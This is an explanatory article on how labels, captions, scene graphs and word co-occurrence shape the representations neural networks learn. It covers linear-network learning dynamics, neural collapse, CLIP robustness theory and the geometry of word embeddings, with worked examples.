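# How the relational structure of training data shapes the abstractions neural networks learn

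## What labels, captions, scene graphs and text tell a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides in advance what the units in the middle layers should stand for, so a network that learns to name animals may also learn to separate furry things from smooth ones without being programmed to.

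The distinctions a network learns may depend on its training data. Some datasets pair each picture with one category name. Others also record how things relate. A caption can describe a dog chasing a ball, for example, and ordinary text connects thousands of things without any pictures. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology have asked whether a network trained on relations learns different concepts from one trained only on category names.

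### Representations and abstractions

A network's representation of an input is the list of values, called activations, that the units in a layer take for that input. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a representation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The distances between points show which distinctions the network keeps or drops. If all photographs of dogs land close together and all photographs of cats land somewhere else, the representation keeps the difference between dogs and cats but drops the differences between breeds.

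An abstraction, or concept, is a distinction or dimension that a representation encodes while discarding other detail. It does not have to match any word or be something a person would recognise.

### One photograph, five training signals

Take a photograph of a dog chasing a ball on grass. Five kinds of dataset might hold the following for it.

| Signal | What accompanies the pixels |
|---|---|
| Class label | dog |
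| Tags | ball, chase, dog, grass (in no order) |
| Caption | A dog chases a ball across the grass. |
| Scene graph | Objects: dog, ball, grass. Attributes: dog is brown, ball is red. Relations: chasing(dog, ball), on(dog, grass), on(ball, grass) |
| No annotation | nothing |

The label leaves out the ball, the grass and the chase. The tags include all three, but the same four tags would also fit a picture of a dog asleep on the grass while a child chases a ball. Only the caption and the scene graph specify who is chasing what.

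Captions also have gaps, because people leave out what seems not worth mentioning. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds this effect in the image-and-text datasets used to train current models, where captions tend to omit spatial words such as "left of" and temporal words such as "before", and rarely include counts or negations. A real caption for this photograph would probably leave out which side of the dog the ball is on.

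A scene graph is an annotation that lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) provides scene graphs for about 108,000 photographs, built from crowd workers' descriptions, with an average of 21 objects and 18 relationships per image. Each relationship runs from a subject to an object, so the graph distinguishes a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog. Annotating images this way is expensive, and *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) puts Visual Genome at about a thousandth of the size of the image-and-text datasets used to train large models.

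Even unannotated images reflect human choices. Sariyildiz, Perez and Larlus (2020) point out in *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* that most methods that use no labels still train on ImageNet, whose makers picked a balanced range of categories. They add that these methods learn worse features from raw photographs.

Running text can describe how objects relate without an accompanying photograph. The sentence "The dog chased the ball until it rolled under the hedge" connects a dog, a ball and a hedge, and a large body of text contains billions of such sentences.

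Relational structure is whatever a dataset records about how items relate to one another, beyond the category each belongs to. Label-only data pairs each input with one category name and does not record how the categories relate. Relation-rich data, such as captions, scene graphs and running text, states or implies relations. A single set of tags states no relation, but a million sets together can imply one, because "dog" appears with "ball" far more often than with "bookcase". A co-occurrence matrix is a table of how often each pair of items appears together, usually corrected for how common each item is.

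### Three differences between a label and a caption

Replacing the label with the caption simultaneously raises the number of named concepts from one to four, increases the amount of information, and adds an explicit relation to the data.

The information that a caption adds to a label can be roughly counted in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pin something down. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 equally common words. One label carries about 10 bits, and an unordered set of four tags about 35. Putting the four words in order, which settles who chases whom, adds at most 4.6 more. In practice it adds less, because anyone who knows that dogs chase balls could guess most of the order from the words. So of the roughly 30 bits that separate the caption from the label, about 25 come from naming more things. Bits are only a crude guide to what helps a learner.

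Suppose a network trained on captions places dogs closer to balls than a network trained on labels does. The relations stated in the captions could explain this, but so could the fact that the label-trained network never had to recognise a ball, or that it received less information about each image. The comparison therefore can't show that the relations were the cause.

A better experiment changes one thing at a time. Tags and captions can use the same words and differ only in sentence structure. Replacing the label "dog" with "border collie" adds information but still names one thing. Reversing an arrow in a scene graph changes the relation but keeps every named concept, as when Herzig and colleagues turn "dog chasing cat" into "cat chasing dog".

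Sariyildiz and colleagues trained image networks from scratch to predict tags drawn from captions, first using only nouns, then nouns and adjectives, then verbs as well. They also fed whole captions to a language model, sorted the resulting vectors into clusters and used the cluster numbers as labels. Networks trained on the tags alone learned features competitive with those from other training methods of the time, and the whole-caption clusters did no better than the tags. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting sentence structure, although a cluster number conveys little of a sentence's detail.

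### How each signal trains a network

In classification, the network assigns a probability to every possible label, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. If the correct label is "dog" and the network assigns it 70%, the penalty is the same whether the other 30% goes to "wolf" or to "bookcase".

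CLIP-style training is named after the model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It uses two encoders, networks that turn an image or a sentence into a vector. Each step takes a batch of N images and their N captions, and pushes the vectors of the N matching pairs together and those of all the mismatched pairs apart. The original model was trained on 400 million pairs from the web, so its targets were free-form sentences instead of a classifier's fixed list of names. Still, the encoders need only enough detail to tell the captions in a batch apart. If no other caption in the batch mentions both a dog and a ball, those two nouns identify the photograph, and the step does little to train the encoders to represent who is chasing whom.

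A captioning network trains on the same pairs, but it produces the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from the image and the tokens so far. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* that the early tokens depend on the image more than the late ones. After "a dog chases a", for example, "ball" is a fair guess even without the image. In one variant they therefore made the network predict the whole caption at once, from the image alone, for three-quarters of the training examples.

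Self-supervised vision training uses images without labels or captions. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) tried a simple form of it in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. They treated each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images as its own class, so the network had to tell each image from all the others. A simple classifier using the resulting features then put 46.5% of test images in the correct category out of ImageNet's original 1,000.

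Next-word prediction works similarly for text. The network receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word, and the passage itself contains the answer. The network can better predict what follows "the dog chased the" if it has learned which things dogs chase.

### Relations in label-only data

Trained classifiers confuse a dog with a wolf more readily than with a bookcase, even though the classification penalty is the same for both mistakes. Wu and colleagues start from the observation that a classifier shown a leopard gives much more weight to "jaguar" than to "bookcase". The labels cannot be the source of this pattern, since they treat all three categories as equally different. Leopards and jaguars look alike, and a network that responds to spots and fur will respond to both.

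Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and merged the categories into five arbitrary pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They then trained a network on the merged labels. Earlier work had found that, late in training, the last-layer representations of all examples with the same label shrink towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. The network's representations did form five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original categories. Using only these sub-clusters and the number of original categories, Yang and colleagues recovered ten groups and classified new pictures into them with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

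The effect appeared in two families of network, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. It was also weaker when the merged categories resembled each other. Under a shared label for vehicles, the networks mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept buses separate. Images therefore provide information about which things are alike, and they do so best when the differences are large.

Label-only datasets also contain relations beyond those given by the labels. A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a ball, and a network could in principle learn that the two go together. The term "label-only" describes just the annotation. The data itself always has some relational structure, so it differs from relation-rich data only in degree.

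### Probes, RSA and CKA

To find out what a network has learned, researchers mostly rely on three measurements.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property from a network's frozen representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without altering it. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, a probe for the ImageNet category was wrong 99% of the time from the pixels and 31% of the time from the last block of layers. Each layer works only from the one before, so the later layers add no information to what is in the pixels, but they make that information easier for a simple model to use.

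A successful probe shows that a property is readable from a network, but showing that training made it readable requires a baseline, such as an untrained network. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise distances over the same items. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method to neuroscience so that researchers would not have to match a model's units one by one with brain recordings. Three made-up networks illustrate the method. Network A has two units, with activations (0, 0) for dog, (0, 3) for wolf and (4, 0) for ball. For the same items in the same order, network B has a single unit with activations 3, 6 and 1, and network C has two units with activations (0, 0),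 (6, 0) and (0, 8). The distances are as follows.

| | dog–wolf | dog–ball | wolf–ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Network B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Network C | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The last step is to correlate the rows. A and C correlate perfectly, even though their activations look different, because C is A with the units swapped and the scale doubled. A and B correlate at 0.65. Both put wolf and ball furthest apart, but the dog is nearer the wolf in A and nearer the ball in B, as one might expect from data in which dogs and balls often appear together. Three distances are too few to support a conclusion, but a study with 100 items has 4,950. The same method works when one network takes images and the other takes text. Cross-modal alignment is the degree to which two such models arrange the same items similarly.

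Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks, one row per item, after subtracting each unit's average. In its common linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

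where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling a representation leaves it unchanged. Networks A and C again score 1. A and B score 0.88, well above their RSA correlation of 0.65, so numbers from the two methods are not interchangeable.

Kornblith and colleagues also show that CKA weights each direction by its variance. If two networks share one direction with a variance of 10, and each has ten more directions, each with a variance of 1, that are uncorrelated with the other network's, their CKA is 0.91. Two networks can therefore score as almost identical when they agree on a broad division, such as animals against objects, but differ on nearly everything finer.

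### Does the world fix the abstractions, or the training?

One view is that the structure of the world determines which abstractions a network learns. Dogs, balls and grass differ in so many ways at once that any capable learner should end up separating them, however the data is annotated. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a version of this view, and so is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data develop more similar representations as they improve. The opposite view is that the training data and task determine the abstractions. A network keeps what its training rewards, so if training never requires it to distinguish chasing from fleeing, nothing pushes the network to represent the difference.

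Both the images and the training task seem to shape the representations a network learns. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, representations grouped by the content of the pictures early in training and by the labels later, with traces of both at the end. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. The task matters even when the data stays the same. Tschannen and colleagues trained captioning and CLIP-style models on the same image–caption pairs with the same amount of compute. Classifiers built on the frozen features did about equally well on ImageNet, scoring 81.3% for the mixed captioning variant and 81.4% for the CLIP-style model. On questions that require reading text in a picture, the captioning features scored 62.2% and the CLIP-style features 56.5%.

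## Theory: what networks learn from labels and from lists of attributes

A list of attributes is about the simplest data that relates items to one another. "A canary can move" and "a salmon can move" give canaries and salmon a shared attribute, while the category names "canary" and "salmon" give them nothing in common. For a very simple kind of network, one can calculate exactly how this difference affects the representations it learns.

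### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed deep linear networks. Such a network has a hidden layer between its input and its output, but each layer only multiplies the values before it by a matrix of weights, without the nonlinear steps that practical networks add. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output is a prediction of the item's attributes:

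$$\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$$

Training repeatedly nudges the two weight matrices, W¹ and W², to reduce the squared difference between the predicted attributes and the real ones. If the nudges are small, only two statistics of the data matter. The first is how the inputs correlate with each other. Saxe and colleagues assume that they hardly do, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The second is the input–output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each attribute goes with each item. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes:

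$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u^{\alpha} v^{\alpha\top}$$

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items (v) with a pattern over the attributes (u). One mode might separate animals from plants and link that split to whether an item moves or has roots. The singular value s measures how strong the mode is in the data.

A network that starts from small random weights learns each mode independently of the others. The mode's strength inside the network, a, grows over time t as

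$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where a₀ is its starting value and τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first, because the change in each weight matrix is proportional to the size of the other, and both start near zero. Then it speeds up, and finally it levels off at s. The whole process takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a mode with twice the strength takes roughly half as long.

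The order in which a network learns its modes depends on the hidden layer as well as on the data. A network with a single weight matrix, and so no hidden layer, can compute the same functions, but it learns a mode of strength s in a time of about τ ln(s/a₀). Because the strength appears only inside the logarithm, the network learns all its modes at nearly the same time.

### Canary, salmon, rose and oak

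A small example, adapted from one that Saxe and colleagues use, shows where the modes come from. Four living things have three attributes each:

- canary: grows, moves, flies
- salmon: grows, moves, swims
- rose: grows, has roots, has petals
- oak: grows, has roots, has bark

Counting the attributes that each pair shares gives this table.

| | Canary | Salmon | Rose | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
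| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An eigenmode of the table is a pattern of numbers over the four items that is only scaled by a constant when multiplied by the table. One example is the pattern with +1 for each animal and −1 for each plant. The canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, the salmon's row also gives 3, and the two plants' rows give −3. Multiplying by the table triples every number in the pattern, so its eigenvalue is 3. The singular value s is the square root of the eigenvalue. The last column gives the learning time from the formula above, with τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001.

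| Eigenmode | Canary | Salmon | Rose | Oak | Eigenvalue | s | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 7 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 3 | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Rose against oak | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 1 | 6.9 |

The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it learns to tell a canary from a salmon, even though the data doesn't include the categories "animal" and "plant". It learns the broader split first because moving and having roots each apply to two items, while flying applies to only one.

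This order produces a temporary mistake. Suppose the network has learned only the first two eigenmodes. It treats a canary and a salmon alike, so its prediction that each one flies is 0.5. The third eigenmode later raises the prediction for the canary to 1 and lowers the prediction for the salmon to 0. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a simulation, and they compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones.

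The hidden layer still separates animals from plants after training. The canary and the salmon are 1.41 apart, and each is 1.65 from either plant.

If each item has its own category name instead of a list of attributes, no two items share anything, so the table has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Every pattern is then an eigenmode with the same eigenvalue, and the labels give no more reason to group the canary with the salmon than with the oak. The network learns everything at once, at time 6.9, and every pair of items ends up 1.41 apart.

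In this model, the grouping comes entirely from the overlap between the attribute lists. The labels also contain less information than the lists, but that isn't why the split disappears. If each item had three attributes that no other item shared, the table would have 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The network would learn faster, at time 4.3, but again no split would come first and all the distances would be equal.

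### From four items to larger datasets

Saxe and colleagues applied the same analysis to larger datasets, generated from an artificial evolutionary tree in which attributes pass down the branches and occasionally mutate. Broad distinctions then have the largest singular values, so the network learns them first. But narrower distinctions can have larger singular values if the members of each broad group have little in common. If the items form a ring, with each resembling its neighbours, the modes are wave patterns instead of categories.

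Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items and K_f typical attributes, hidden among N_o items and N_f attributes. An attribute of the category appears in its members with probability p, and attributes otherwise appear with probability q. The network can pick out the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

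With 1,000 items, 1,600 attributes, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items and 40 attributes scores 1.26 and is learnable, but one of 30 items and 30 attributes scores 0.71 and cannot be distinguished from noise.

What a network learns also depends on its starting weights. Two networks that start from different small random weights learn the same similarities between items, even though their individual units respond differently. If the random starting weights are large, two networks can learn different internal similarities even when their outputs are identical. So even in this very simple setting, the data determines the abstractions only under certain training conditions.

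The order of learning seems to extend to text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that networks learn concepts fastest when they have the largest singular values in a matrix of which words follow which contexts. But the linear theory explains little about relations such as chasing. Saxe and colleagues list several abilities that need nonlinear processing, including binding items to roles in events, which distinguishes the dog that chases from the dog that is chased.

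### Neural collapse

The last layers of image classifiers can end up with a structure much like that of the four labelled items, even though these networks are nonlinear and their inputs are photographs instead of arbitrary item codes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of network on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, with the same number of images in each class. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly.

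In neural collapse, each class shrank towards a single point, and the class averages, measured from the centre of all the data, became equally long and equally far apart. The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average, and the network ended up picking the class whose average was nearest.

A short calculation gives the angle between the averages. Take K vectors of length 1 that sum to zero, with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which must equal zero, so

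$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

In a fully collapsed network, the averages of three classes form a triangle, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two, and the averages of four classes form a tetrahedron, with a cosine of −0.33. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the cosine is −0.001, so any two averages are almost at right angles. No arrangement can push all the classes further apart. Dogs are as far from wolves as from bookcases, so the averages don't show which classes are alike.

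Theorists usually explain this with the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer representation of each training example as a point that can move anywhere. They then look for the arrangement of points with the lowest penalty. Labels are normally one-hot encoded, meaning that each is a list of zeros with a single 1, so the labels of any two classes are at right angles. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) used a squared-error version of the model to study other encodings. They proved that if the classes are equally large, the representations of each class still shrink to a point under any encoding. But they conjecture that the class averages end up equally far apart only if the label vectors already are.

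They also proved that rotating all the label vectors together leaves the best class averages unchanged, so the averages depend only on the lengths of the label vectors and the angles between them. This is the same kind of information as the table of shared attributes. Labels that put dogs nearer to wolves than to bookcases would therefore favor class averages arranged in the same way.

The equal distances depend on the assumptions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points to models in which this arrangement is no longer optimal when training also favours low-dimensional representations. More fundamentally, the unconstrained features model leaves out the images, so it cannot account for any similarity that comes from them.

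### Similarity that comes from the inputs

When the inputs resemble each other, a classifier trained on one-hot labels learns broad categories first, much like the linear network with its attributes. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the 1,000 labels and scored their answers by broad group: 522 kinds of artefact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups in 6 epochs (passes through the training data), but took 64 epochs to do so on three random groups of the same sizes. This head start probably comes from the images.

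Malashin and colleagues also compared distances in the network with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy of categories. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then fell. The broad categories that the network learned early had partly faded from its representation by the end of training.

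In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) followed this rise and fall in an artificial language whose structure they knew exactly. Each of the 800 inputs had an identity number, a colour term such as "dark red" and a shape term such as "small circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels, such as "red circle", but the labels did not record that a red circle and a red square share a colour. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and used RSA to compare their representations with two tables, one that counted shared colours and shapes and one that treated all the labels as equally different.

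By epoch 30 the largest network grouped its inputs by shared colour and shape, and for some networks the correlation with the first table was close to 1. By epoch 10,000 the grouping had weakened and the representations had become closer to equally far apart. Larger networks showed both stages more clearly, so limited capacity did not cause the early grouping. The pattern also appeared in two more complicated languages, though in one of them, which had nested grammar, the groups were still faintly visible at the end of training, especially in narrow networks.

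Zhao and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a much simpler model, which adds up one vector per input word and rescales the sum to a fixed length. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first step of training moves the representations towards the shared-attribute arrangement, but that the best possible solution puts them at equal distances from each other. If the model doesn't rescale the sum, it keeps the shared-attribute arrangement permanently, so a small change in architecture can decide whether the representations continue to reflect the similarity of the inputs.

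These networks saw the same few examples thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their text only about once, so language models may stop well before the collapsed stage. Image classifiers can also keep some of the structure of their inputs for a long time. Yang and colleagues still saw sub-clusters inside coarsely labelled classes after 1,000 epochs. When they split each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random into two labels, the network first formed ten clusters, and the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than other pairs were at the end of training. They also proved that in a small nonlinear network trained on four well-separated groups of points sharing two labels, groups with the same label stay distinct in the hidden layer.

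Sub-clusters can persist alongside the fading that Zhao and colleagues observed, because a class can shrink to a tiny cloud that still has parts inside it while the clouds move towards equal distances from one another. The collapse is also partly specific to the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not collapse in the same way on test images.

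So a network trained on labels can learn which things are alike, but once it can name every training example, training no longer rewards keeping that knowledge. Training on lists of attributes still does, because the network must keep predicting the attributes that things share.

### How captions let classes share features

Captions can also let a network learn about one class from photographs of another. Suppose that every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, while some photographs labelled "wolf" have a bare tree in the background. A classifier trained on labels is not rewarded for recognising the bare tree, so it may treat greenness as part of being a tree. A caption that mentions both the wolf and the bare tree provides evidence that trees can be leafless.

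Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a theory of CLIP-style training. They describe each scene as a list of feature strengths, and treat the image and the caption as two versions of the list. With linear encoders and a simplified training penalty, the similarity between an image with features z and a caption with features z′ is approximately

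$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, z_i\, z'_j$$

The matrix C measures how strongly each feature i in the training images is associated with each feature j in their captions. Its role is similar to that of the input–output correlation matrix in the linear network.

In this model, each class has a core feature, such as the shape of a tree, and a misleading feature, such as greenness. The two always appear together in training photographs of that class but are independent in the real world. Both features appear more weakly, and independently of each other, in photographs of other classes. Those background appearances raise the weight that connects tree shapes to captions about trees but leave the weight that connects greenness to those captions unchanged.

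Suppose there are 4,000 classes, greenness is ten times as strong a feature as tree shape, and features are a third as strong in the background as in their own class. For a photograph of a bare tree, the tree shape adds 0.112 to the match with the tree caption, and the missing green subtracts 0.05. The total is still higher than for any other class, so the model classifies the photograph correctly. If trees never appeared in other classes, the tree shape would add only 0.0005, and the answer would depend on greenness. Under the original conditions, Xue and colleagues proved that the CLIP-style model classifies every real-world image correctly, while a classifier trained on labels gets at most 60% right.

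The captions have to mention enough of what is in the picture, which in this example means about 90% of the features outside the main class. Above that threshold the model is always right, and below it accuracy is at most 50%. With 10,000 classes the threshold drops to about 36%, because there are more chances to see a tree in the background. If the captions only repeat the labels, the advantage disappears. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so they could fall on either side of such a threshold.

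Captions can also help within a single class. If cows vary a lot but almost always stand on plain green grass, a label-trained classifier tends to rely on the grass because it varies less. CLIP-style training requires the model to distinguish the captions of different cows, which gives more weight to features that vary. In one version of the model, a label-trained classifier scores at most 67% once cows and grass are independent, while a CLIP-style one scores at least 81%, close to the best possible 85%. The captions must describe how the cows differ, since describing differences in the grass has almost no effect. Xue and colleagues confirmed this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds.

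Xue and colleagues also trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using the photographs and captions of two real datasets, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. CLIP-style networks lost less accuracy on the altered images than label-trained ones, and replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. However, the CLIP-style networks were less accurate on ordinary images, so the two kinds scored similarly on the altered ones. They also cite researchers who, after an earlier experiment, attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to the variety of its training images.

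Even if the theory is right, it is limited evidence about the concepts in the image encoder. Its results concern zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image with a short description of each class. Xue and colleagues argue that fitting a new classifier to the image representations with labelled examples brings back the weakness of label training. The gain may therefore lie partly in how the model matches images to text.

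The theory also treats a caption as a list of features with no grammar, so it would make the same prediction for the tags "wolf", "snow" and "bare tree" as for the sentence "A wolf is standing in the snow under a bare tree."

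## Theory: how co-occurrence in data fixes the geometry of concepts

Ordinary text seldom lists the attributes of a canary, but the word "canary" appears near "cage" and "sing" more often than it would by chance. For one simple family of language models, counts of how often words appear near each other are enough to calculate which distinctions a model learns and how it arranges words along them.

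### Word embeddings and their eigenmodes

A word embedding is a single vector that represents a word wherever it appears. The widely used 2013 method word2vec learns embeddings by moving a window through a large body of text. Training raises the inner product of two words' vectors, a measure of how closely they align, when the words share a window, and lowers it for words paired at random. The model receives each word as an arbitrary code, so at the start "January" is no closer to "February" than to "bookcase", and every similarity must come from the relations between words.

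Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what this training produces. They replaced word2vec's penalty with an approximation that is accurate for short vectors, and weighted the word pairs so that common words such as "the" would not dominate. Up to constants, the penalty is then

$$\lVert WW^{\top} - M^{\star}\rVert_F^2$$

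where W has one row per word, so that WWᵀ is the table of all the inner products. Training pushes this table towards M*, the normalized co-occurrence matrix:

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j appear in the same window. The entry for two words is 0 if they co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often as that, and −2 if they never co-occur.

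An embedding with d dimensions is usually far too small to reproduce the whole matrix. Karkada and colleagues proved that the best it can do is to keep the d strongest eigenmodes:

$$W = \Phi_d\,\Lambda_d^{1/2}$$

The columns of Φ_d are the eigenmodes with the largest eigenvalues, and Λ_d holds those eigenvalues. A word's coordinate in each direction is therefore its value in one eigenmode, multiplied by the square root of that mode's eigenvalue. (Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change their geometry.) The model learns the modes one at a time, strongest first, along the same S-shaped curve as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues. The formula for the final embeddings is a theorem. The derivation of how training reaches them from a random start is not yet rigorous, but the researchers expect it could be made so.

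Earlier theorists knew that word2vec approximates a similar matrix, made of the logarithms of P_ij/(P_iP_j), but not which part of it a small embedding keeps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Embeddings calculated directly from M* solved 66.3%, but those calculated from the logarithms solved only 8.4%. The logarithms do worse because they go to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

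The strongest modes match broad topics in Wikipedia. The top mode is closest to personal names, the next to words about government and the third to words about geography. By the hundredth mode, no topic is recognisable. The size of the embedding therefore affects which abstractions it contains. The step from "went" to "going", for example, lies mostly along a few strong modes, so enlarging the embedding sharpens that distinction at first but later adds noise.

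### Four seasons

The seasons are a small example of how relations become a shape. Suppose each season has a relation strength of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has four eigenmodes.

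| Eigenmode | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2 |
| Winter against summer | + | 0 | − | 0 | 1 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | + | 0 | − | 1 |
| Winter and summer against the other two | + | − | + | − | 0 |

Centering the embeddings by subtracting their average removes the mode all four share. The last mode has no strength, so two dimensions remain. Winter is at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). Neighbouring seasons are 1 apart and opposite seasons are 1.41 apart, so the four words form a square in seasonal order.

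If the data records no relations between the seasons, all four are equally far apart and the centered embedding is a regular tetrahedron, as in neural collapse with four classes. The tetrahedron doesn't show that spring follows winter. It also needs three dimensions, while the square needs two, so in this case the relations make the representation more compact.

A slight change to the relations bends the square. If opposite seasons have a strength of 0.25 instead of 0, the last eigenvalue rises from 0 to 0.25. Winter and summer then move 0.25 above the plane, and spring and autumn move 0.25 below it, forming a saddle.

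### Months, years and places

Month names in real text behave much like this example. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of months appear near each other in Wikipedia. The counts, corrected for how common each month is, depend almost entirely on the interval between the two months. The corrected count for January and February, for example, is about the same as for November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the matrix of counts unchanged.

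The symmetry determines the eigenmodes. If a shift leaves the matrix unchanged, then shifting an eigenmode must give another eigenmode with the same eigenvalue. Waves meet this condition, because a shifted sine wave is just a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Let x run from −1 to 1 over the year, and let co-occurrence fall exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by σ. With many evenly spaced words, the embedding of the word at position x is, up to an overall scale,

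$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\;\dots\big), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The next two trace a circle twice a year with a smaller amplitude, about half as large if σ = 1. Plotting the three strongest directions therefore gives a circle that bends up and down twice, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

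Years do not wrap around, so their embeddings form an open curve. The coordinates are still sinusoids, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. The strongest direction mostly runs from the earliest years to the latest, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends, so the curve looks like a horseshoe. Weaker directions add ripples. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry.

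Researchers had already found that a linear probe can read latitude, longitude and dates from a language model's activations. This is possible even if the underlying coordinates are waves, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the simplest one-dimensional case, a probe recovers 61% of the variance in position using only the slowest frequency, 89% using five frequencies and 94% using ten. In general, the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of directions the probe uses and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted decline when they fitted probes to the embeddings of years from 1900 to 2020.

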